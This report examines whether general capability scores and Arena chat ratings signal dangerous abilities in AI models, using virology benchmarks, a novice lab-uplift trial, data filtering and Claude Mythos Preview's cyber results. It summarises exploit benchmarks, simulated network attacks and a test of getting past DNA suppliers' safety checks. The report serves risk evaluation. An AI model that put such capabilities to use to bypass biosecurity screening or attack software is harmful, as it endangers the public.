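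Style control lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. It does not directly correct for tone, agreement or luck. LMSYS said it could add refusal-related words as a feature, but it did not. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji to the correction, the experimental Maverick dropped in rank and Claude 3.7 rose.

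Style control can also remove credit for real quality. Someone who asks for help with a proof may need a long answer, and a strong model may use headings because they make the answer clearer. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may rise together for reasons its method cannot detect.

It is therefore unclear whether the corrected ratings are a better guide to ability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested this in *What Wins a Vote?*, using 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena. For the 38 models with an Epoch Capabilities Index score, the rank correlation between rating and score was 0.717 before a correction for formatting and 0.703 after it. Correcting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. The formatting correction lowered the correlation on all seven capability measures, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance.

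*RSI Arena* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and style control narrowed the spread of ratings from 365 points to 208. But the correlation between human ratings and progress on benchmarks only moved from 0.73 to 0.72. Correcting for style shows how much a chat rating depends on presentation, but these studies give no reason to think that the corrected rating measures ability.

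### Abilities that voters seldom test

A model can gain a new ability and win almost no additional votes. If 1% of Arena requests involved finding and exploiting software flaws, and a new model won all of those comparisons instead of half, its overall win rate would rise from 50% to 50.5%. That is a gain of about 3.5 rating points, which is less than the standard error of a rating based on 3,000 votes.

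Chat ratings are also a poor measure of long agent work and expert biology, because few visitors want to wait for hours while a model works through a computer network, and few could tell whether a detailed answer about virology was right. Singh and colleagues point to one set of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A model built for one specialist field may therefore get an ordinary rating, or a poor one if its developer has neglected conversation.

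Restrictions also hide ability. A model that refuses to write an attack program looks no more dangerous to voters than one that cannot write it. A developer may also keep its most capable model off public leaderboards, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, leaving that model without a public rating.

Two Google models on Compar:IA show how far a chat ranking can depart from general capability. On 27 July 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues recorded these positions on its live leaderboard:

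| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.90 | 15 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140.33 | 5 | 12 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the more capable model, but it ranked ten places below Gemini 2.5 Flash in the chat ranking, and fifteen places below with style control. Its 14.6-point lead on the index is large enough that Epoch AI's formula gives it an expected score of about 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, compared with about 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chat ranking alone gave no reason to test Gemini 3.1 Pro more carefully than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

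The comparison is limited because Compar:IA's voters mostly write in French, the ranks do not show how many rating points separated the models, and the index measures general capability, not danger. The two rankings agreed fairly well across all 38 models, but they may not agree on the particular model for which a developer has to schedule a safety test.

### Which error matters more

If a company uses ratings to schedule safety tests, missing a dangerous ability is a more serious error than running an unnecessary test. An unnecessary test prompted by an inflated rating wastes money and the time of scarce specialists, but the company can limit the waste by running automated tests first. A few days of these would probably show that a more flattering model had not become better at hacking. If ratings don't reflect a real gain in ability, the company has no prompt to look for it and may start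 selling the model without a full evaluation.

A developer may also be unable to undo a release. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about 24 hours because the model ran on its own systems. Meta could not have fully withdrawn Maverick, because anyone could keep a copy of the weights.

Inflated ratings also make missed gains more likely if the trigger is a rise over the previous model's rating. If Meta had used the experimental Maverick's 1417 as its baseline, a successor rated 1417 would have shown no gain, even if it were much more capable than the Maverick that people could download.

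## Biology: high test scores, laboratory trials and models with knowledge removed

A chat rating can rise without any gain in ability, but when a model's general ability does rise, it may also become more useful to someone planning a biological attack. Models have plainly learned more virology as they have improved. It is much less clear that they have become better at helping an untrained person do laboratory work. Developers can also weaken the link between general ability and dangerous ability by changing what a model learns.

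### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, built the *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT) to measure the practical knowledge that virologists usually pick up from colleagues. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test covers methods useful for both medicine and misuse, but leaves out the material that SecureBio judged most hazardous.

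SecureBio also gave virologists questions chosen to match their specialities. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

Strict marking partly explains that low figure. In the multiple-response format, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Suppose every question had five statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time. The virologist would get all five right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Judging each statement correctly 85% of the time would double the score to 44%, so a model with twice the experts' score doesn't have twice their knowledge.

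| Model | Date | VCT score | Virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | 100% |

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and reported the GPT-5.6 Sol score in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, whose score appears in *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card. Different testers may get different performance from the same model, so the three-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence of a difference in capability.

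The best score in the table rose by 10 percentage points in the six months to April 2025 and by 14 in the following year. The pace slowed whether we compare percentage points or the odds of a correct answer. Gains in hacking scores on Cybench did not slow in the same way. However, the highest achievable score on the VCT may be below 100%, because SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key.

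Models' virology knowledge also began to improve rapidly before their hacking skill did. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, months before reasoning models appeared. SecureBio attributes this to the models' training text, which contains the combined knowledge of many specialists, scattered through papers, forums and patents. That explanation fits Ren and colleagues' finding that hazardous biology knowledge is closely linked to training compute.

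SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines its biology results using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Comparing each model's gains on the two indexes would test the link more directly than any single benchmark could.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Answering questions about an experiment is easier than making one work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. Everyone first had four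 hours of training in using AI.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

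The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five people without it completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
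| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, from a pooled model | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The interval for the main outcome is so wide that AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would still have had about a one in four chance of missing it.

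The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. A P value of 0.059 means that chance alone would produce an advantage this large about 6% of the time. The result for regular attenders is stronger, but dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the groups. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

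After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI raises success on a typical task. Their best estimate was that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with an upper limit of about 2.6. This after-the-fact analysis deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it uses far more of the data.

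Hong and colleagues' records suggest why models that beat most virologists on the VCT helped so little. On the DNA task, the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. A virologist might have noticed the mistakes, but a novice may not know what to question. Much of the VCT depends on reading images, yet two fifths of the AI group never uploaded one. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

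Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Arena visitors vote after reading an answer, usually long before they could find out that it had failed in the lab.

### What the result means for later models

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a very large benefit, but it cannot show that later models would help as little. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 of the study and to Claude Opus 4.1 only on day 35. The strongest models of 2026 score roughly 10 points higher on the VCT than o3 did, and people are also getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and point to newer biology systems that make fewer errors with genetic sequences.

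The trial also did not measure every step needed to cause harm. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, so the real work is harder than the trial. However, an experienced biologist might gain more from the same model than the novices did.

The larger limitation for our question is that the trial measured laboratory help only once. We would need to repeat the same trial on a later generation of models to find out whether that help rises with general ability.

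Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic also treats several models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. These are judgements about risk, and a null result from 2025 does not contradict them.

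### Trials of written plans

In some newer trials, people write a plan instead of carrying it out. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists wrote virology protocols. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent (*Section 2*). Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with Claude Opus 4.6.

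This trial compares a model with a later, more capable one, and the later model helped more. But each of its plans still contained several critical failures, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The trial also differs from Hong and colleagues' trial in the participants, the models and the kind of work, so we cannot tell which difference explains the larger effect.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial. The AI company tested whether Beam, its downloadable model, would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an existing downloadable model that is more capable in general. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, ten using a pre-launch version of Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert then scored the plans against 14 criteria.

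The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but most of the difference came from one Kimi user who scored 56, which was 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero.

Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The many zero scores are consistent with that conclusion, but the trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped beyond ordinary resources. The trial's evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3 comes almost entirely from one person.

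### Hiding knowledge and removing it

The link between general ability and hazardous ability also depends on training. Developers can, for example, train a model to refuse. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with especially worrying viruses, yet SecureBio reports that it outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer. GPT-5.6 Sol allows a cleaner comparison, between two versions of the same model. The version without refusal training set a record on a test of getting past DNA suppliers' safety checks, while the version intended for release refused the task outright.

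Two versions with similar general ability can therefore get opposite scores, even though both still have the knowledge. Knowledge and refusal also vary separately from model to model. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics and found only weak to moderate correlations (0.33 to 0.56) among hazardous knowledge, resistance to manipulation and the usefulness of harmful answers once the models complied.

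Filtering the training data goes further, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about those threats but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. It was also hard to restore the missing knowledge, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

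The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is the strongest evidence that the correlation between general and hazardous knowledge is not inevitable. If half of the developers whose models Ren and colleagues studied had filtered out hazardous biology, the correlation could have fallen sharply while general scores stayed almost the same. However, O'Brien and colleagues used small models and tested what they knew. Their experiment doesn't show that a filtered model with search tools would help a skilled person less than an unfiltered one.

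A developer can also leave out specialised training. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is comparable to Claude Fable 5 on many ordinary evaluations but weaker in hacking and biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the two models also differ in other ways.

### Beam's low chemistry score

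Beam scored 62.4% on the chemistry questions of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark that Ren and colleagues used, while GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%. This gap might suggest that Beam is another model with knowledge removed. The table shows the gap alongside others in Reflection's results.

| Test | Beam (%) | GLM-5.3 (%) | GLM-5.3's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90.6 | 91.7 | 1.1 |
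| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 78.2 | 79.7 | 1.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 41.8 | 44.5 | 2.7 |
| Expert academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 36.0 | 42.3 | 6.3 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 80.1 | 88.2 | 8.1 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE 1.1) | 43.3 | 61.0 | 17.7 |
| Advanced biology (World-Class Biology) | 37.9 | 37.5 | −0.4 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 62.4 | 78.2 | 15.8 |

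GLM-5.3's 15.8-point lead in chemistry is far larger than its lead on the other knowledge tests, and with 408 chemistry questions in the benchmark, chance is an unlikely explanation. Some gap is unsurprising because GLM-5.3 is the stronger model overall, but a developer who knew only the two models' science scores would have expected a much smaller one.

Reflection doesn't explain the gap. It says that it filtered harmful content from Beam's training data, but the steps it describes removed duplicates, sexual material and personal information. It also says that future filtering will target specific kinds of harm, which suggests that it didn't filter Beam's data specifically for chemical weapons. Beam's score therefore isn't evidence that filtering works.

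The test format is one possible explanation for the gap. Reflection scored the WMDP questions by checking which of the four answer letters each model gave the highest probability, so the models couldn't reason before answering. A model that relies heavily on working through problems would do worse under those conditions than on GPQA Diamond, where Beam could reason at length. Beam's training data may also have included less chemistry. Refusals can't directly explain the gap, because the method picks a letter even if the model would have refused to answer.

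Beam's virology results make it unlikely that the model lacks hazardous knowledge in general. It came first among 13 downloadable models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with 61%. Kimi K3 scored 60%, although it beat Beam by 25 points on the software engineering test in the table and by 10 points on advanced biology. On the text-only part of the VCT, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%. These differences are too small to show that Beam knows more virology, but Kimi K3's large general lead did not extend visibly to virology. Beam also refused 64.6% of high-risk requests on another SecureBio test, the second-highest rate among the 13 models.

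### What a biology score can decide

A general score can mislead a developer in either direction. A developer who has filtered out hazardous biology may run tests because of a high score and find little. Adding specialised biology data or tools may make a model much more useful for biological work while hardly changing its score.

Running a knowledge test on every new model would catch some of these cases with little effort. It could show that filtering had worked, or reveal a jump that did not show up in the general score. But a rule such as "run a full evaluation on any model that beats human experts" no longer separates current models, because all 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference score of 31% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The weakest scored 48.3%, and the top five were within one point of one another. A developer would need a trial with people to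 find out which of those five would help a novice most, but in Reflection's own trial of two models, 17 of the 20 participants scored zero.

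## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in cyber ability set against a jump in general ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release largely because of its hacking skill. It offered the model only to partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Nine days later it released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes a chart from the company in which Opus 4.7 scores below Mythos Preview.

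Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because Anthropic published both a general capability score and detailed hacking results for it. If the two rose about equally sharply, a developer watching only the general score would still have known to run a full evaluation.

### What came before the decision

Early signs in training first suggested that the model would be very capable across the board. This worried Anthropic enough to hold its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before giving staff wide access. Staff received an early version on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them on its own. Anthropic restricted the model because of these findings, although its safety policy did not require it to.

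Mythos Preview had no public chat rating. To get one, Anthropic would have had to let the Arena's anonymous visitors use the model while deciding whether to withhold it.

### How far general ability jumped

Anthropic measures general capability with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The AECI applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public set, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models have results on both the public and internal benchmarks, so the two sets of results are only weakly linked, and AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

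To find out whether its progress had sped up, the company took the models that had each set a new company record, picked one as a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The *slope ratio* is the later rate of improvement divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three models served as the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The line after the Opus 4.6 break covers only the two months between that model and Mythos Preview, so its slope depends heavily on release dates. A gain of 8 points in two months is 48 points a year, but if the developer had announced the same model two months later, the rate would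 have been 24. The slope ratio is therefore good evidence that something changed, but not of how much.

Mythos Preview's index score is also imprecise, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. In the index, a model's benchmark score rises with its ability along an S-shaped curve. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.2, close to that of the ARC-AGI puzzles, and its difficulty equals the model's ability, five more points of ability would raise the score from 50% to 73%. If the benchmark is 20 points too easy, the same gain would raise the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference.

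To estimate the error, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. It describes the resulting error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large. It also refitted the index as it would have looked at each past release date, to check whether every new model had seemed like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths.

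### How far hacking skill jumped

Mythos Preview initially led Opus 4.6 by 16 points on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Anthropic later revised the Opus 4.6 result from 67% to 74%, which reduces the lead to 9 points, and Epoch AI uses the revised figure. Epoch AI also estimates that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to solve, and suspects that the highest achievable score is lower than the roughly 95% this implies.

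A test built on the Firefox browser shows a larger change. Opus 4.6 had found a set of crashes in Firefox 147, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits only twice. Anthropic made this into a formal evaluation in which the model receives 50 groups of crashes, decides which are worth pursuing, and tries to write an exploit that copies a secret file. It makes five attempts starting from each group, or 250 in all. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so a successful exploit is not yet an attack that would work on somebody's computer.

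Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did this very reliably, though almost every success relied on the same two bugs. In a second version without those bugs, it still beat the older models. It exploited four different bugs in total, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and only some of the time. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in the second version than in the first. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that in the first version Sonnet recognised the two bugs as the most promising, failed to exploit them, and neglected others it could have used.

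A single test can be odd in this way, so it helps to combine many. Epoch AI built its *Cyber-ECI* from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, using a modified form of the method behind its general index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into an attack. The scores came from developers, AISI, security companies and public leaderboards, and they do not all count success the same way. Some allow a model one attempt at each task, while OpenAI's hacking simulations allow sixteen.

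Epoch AI also adjusted for tasks that nobody could complete. In ExploitGym, models try to exploit 898 real flaws, but its designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could lead to the required result. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, so a model that exploited half of the flaws would get an adjusted score of 77%.

On this index, Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend since early 2025 would have reached about 7 months later, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

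Some commentators had seen no such gap between the two models, partly because the first comparisons used benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum. As with the AECI, a large difference in ability becomes a difference of only a point or two on a test that is far too easy. The gap became visible when ExploitGym and ExploitBench came out, because they were hard enough to separate the models. Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from those two tests, AISI's simulated networks, and a test of stealing from faulty cryptocurrency contracts.

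### The two jumps in the same unit

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 places Mythos Preview about 5.8 AECI points above a trend line that rises by about 13.6 points a year. Its general ability was therefore about 5 months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years).

Anthropic's graph shows an error bar for Mythos Preview, but the text gives no figures for it. Anthropic's July estimate for a close successor, Claude Mythos 5, had a 95% interval of about plus or minus 4 points. If the interval for Mythos Preview was similar, its lead in general ability was between about 2 and 9 months.

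| Measure | Months ahead of trend | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, general ability (AECI) | about 5 | about 2 to 9 (95%, borrowed from Mythos 5) |
| Mythos Preview, hacking (Cyber-ECI) | 7 | 3 to 13 (90%) |
| GPT-5.5, hacking (Cyber-ECI) | 3 | 1 to 5 (90%) |

The cyber jump is about 2 months larger than the general jump, a difference well within the uncertainty. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 8 months. The data are therefore consistent with a cyber jump anywhere from no larger than the general jump to more than six months larger.

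Even this rough comparison has limits. The AECI trend follows Anthropic's own record-setting models, while Epoch AI's trend covers models from several companies. The system card shows only a handful of the AECI's benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how many of them test hacking, or how much of the agreement comes from that overlap. A lead in months also measures how far a model is ahead of the trend, not how dangerous it is. A small lead in a skill that is already close to a threshold may matter more than a large lead in another skill.

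Still, a general score would fairly clearly have given warning of Mythos Preview. The model scored above every earlier Anthropic model and above the trend, so any sensible trigger based on that score would have called for a full evaluation.

Anthropic could not have learned from the score which danger to worry about. The company judged that the model's risk profile for known chemical and biological weapons was effectively unchanged. It also judged that the model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Only the hacking evaluations led it to keep the model from the public.

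### Two versions of one model

People also disagreed about GPT-5.5 because they were not all discussing the same version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version, a checkpoint saved during development, from the version that Project Glasswing partners received on 7 April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, and the April version was much stronger.

If GPT-5.5 is a fair stand-in for the early version, later development moved the model from about 3 months ahead of trend to about 7 months ahead, under the same name. The gap between the versions is probably more certain than Epoch AI's overlapping intervals suggest, because both leads are measured against the same trend line and part of the error cancels out.

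Tests on simulated networks support the same conclusion. According to the system card, an early snapshot was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but it failed a simulation of industrial equipment. AISI later found that the April version could complete AISI's own industrial simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. Anthropic doesn't identify the simulation that the early snapshot failed, so it may not be Cooling Tower.

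Nobody has published general scores for both versions, so we can't tell whether general ability rose along with hacking skill. The practical problem for a developer is the timing of the test, because a full evaluation of the early version would have produced accurate results that were out of date by launch.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit for it. Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview made a leap in both. Epoch AI accepts the claim for writing exploits but considers it unproven for finding flaws.

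At first glance, the evidence suggests a large jump in the ability to find software flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

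But spending rose at the same time. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Companies might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent as much on running Opus 4.6 over the same code, but nobody has published a comparison at equal cost. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This is some evidence that weaker models could have found them, although recognising a flaw that someone has already identified may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

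The most sceptical assessment came from the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used library for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and he saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the tools he already had. His experience is evidence against a large practical gain for well-defended software. It is weaker evidence about the model's general ability, because curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world and other AI scanners had already checked it. Few flaws were left to find, so even a much better model would have found very little.

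Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both would follow from skill at exploitation, since a model that can write the exploit can check that the flaw is real. The 7-month lead is for exploit development, and no test of finding flaws in source code was hard enough to produce a similar figure.

### How much the testing budget matters

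All these results also depend on how much computing the testers allowed. AISI measured the effect using a time horizon for hacking, like METR's but set at 80% success instead of 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the leading models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

That is a sevenfold increase, or about 2.8 doublings. Using the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, 2.8 doublings would take about 13 months, so a larger budget alone can shift a model's measured ability by nearly twice the disputed lead.

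The token budget also affects the trend. Newer models make better use of extra computing, and for models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If testers gave old models small budgets and new ones large budgets, the newest model would seem to jump ahead even if progress had been steady. Epoch AI reduced this problem in one of its sources by using only 100-million-token runs on AISI's corporate network, except for one GPT-4o run with a smaller limit. GPT-4o had stopped improving long before it reached that limit.

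A low token limit can also keep a test from showing a jump in ability. In the outside tests that Anthropic reports, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

General scores probably move less than hacking scores when a model gets a larger computing budget. AISI found that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A composite that includes many tests like this could stay fairly flat while the same model showed much more hacking skill with a larger budget.

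### Later models with equal general scores

Models released since April allow a sharper comparison. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it rated only modestly above Mythos Preview in hacking. In July, it released Claude Opus 5, which it had not deliberately trained in hacking. Anthropic reported AECI scores of 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161.3 for Mythos 5, a difference far smaller than the error in either score.

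Claude Mythos 5.1 came out in September, and Anthropic recalculated the AECI for all three models. The table compares the new scores with results from three hacking tests. In ExploitBench, models write exploits for 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. In OSS-Fuzz, they must find a flaw in an open-source program without hints, then try to exploit it.

| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
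|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | 160.7 | 159.5 | 162.0 |
| Firefox: attempts producing a full exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs with any success | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs with a full exploit | 4 | 13 | 17 |

The three AECI scores are within 2.5 points of one another, and each has an interval at least 9 points wide. Recalculating the index moved Mythos 5 by almost 2 points even though the model had not changed. A developer could not have ranked the three models by general ability with any confidence, yet Mythos 5.1 produced more than twice as many ExploitBench exploits as Opus 5. The row for any success on OSS-Fuzz hardly varies. This supports Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them, because the models are about equally good at the first but differ greatly at the second.

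Equal general scores went with roughly equal danger for attacks on small, weakly defended networks, but not for attacks on a well-built browser. In AISI's tests, an early checkpoint of Opus 5 completed the corporate network simulation in 8 of 10 attempts, and AISI judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview of attacking small, weakly defended networks. Such networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can get far into them without writing a difficult new exploit.

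Anthropic now reads the April jump as a one-time event that moved the whole trend line up. On that reading, the slope ratio of up to 4.3 reflected a single step rather than a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Later scores support this. Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly on the old trend line, whereas a permanent speed-up should have kept Anthropic's models pulling away from it. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview had been ahead because of its larger size. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the AECI rose by 2.5 points in twelve weeks, or about 11 points a year, which is close to the old rate. Successful ExploitBench runs rose by two thirds over the same period.

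The newest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found improvement in discovering vulnerabilities, which had been flat from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, but organisations must apply for Mythos.

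The public can therefore rate only the safeguarded version. When Anthropic's software flagged hacking requests made to Fable 5.1, it sent most of them to the older Opus 4.8, and the two models' results on hacking tests were nearly identical. In November, Arena's voters rated Fable 5.2 one point below Opus 4.6, which had produced two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts.

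## Claude Opus 4.8 and Amazon Nova Premier: uneven gains within one company's models

On 28 May 2026, seven weeks after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 to everyone. It was the company's most capable generally available model, though weaker overall than Mythos Preview. In the system card, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview, so it ran only automated tests for biological danger. It did not have experts try to get weapons work out of the model or volunteers try to do biology with its help. A trigger is meant to settle whether such tests are needed, and the card gives enough detail to check Anthropic's reasoning.

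### Why Anthropic left out the tests with people

The argument mostly concerns novel weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic assumed that Opus 4.8 could significantly help people with basic technical training, and it applied strong safeguards by default. An uplift trial could hardly have changed that decision. For novel weapons, the threshold is whether a model could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The reasoning has three premises:

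1. Mythos Preview went through the full evaluation and did not cross the threshold. Its weak points were open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses.
2. Opus 4.8 is no better than Mythos Preview at the skills that matter for such weapons.
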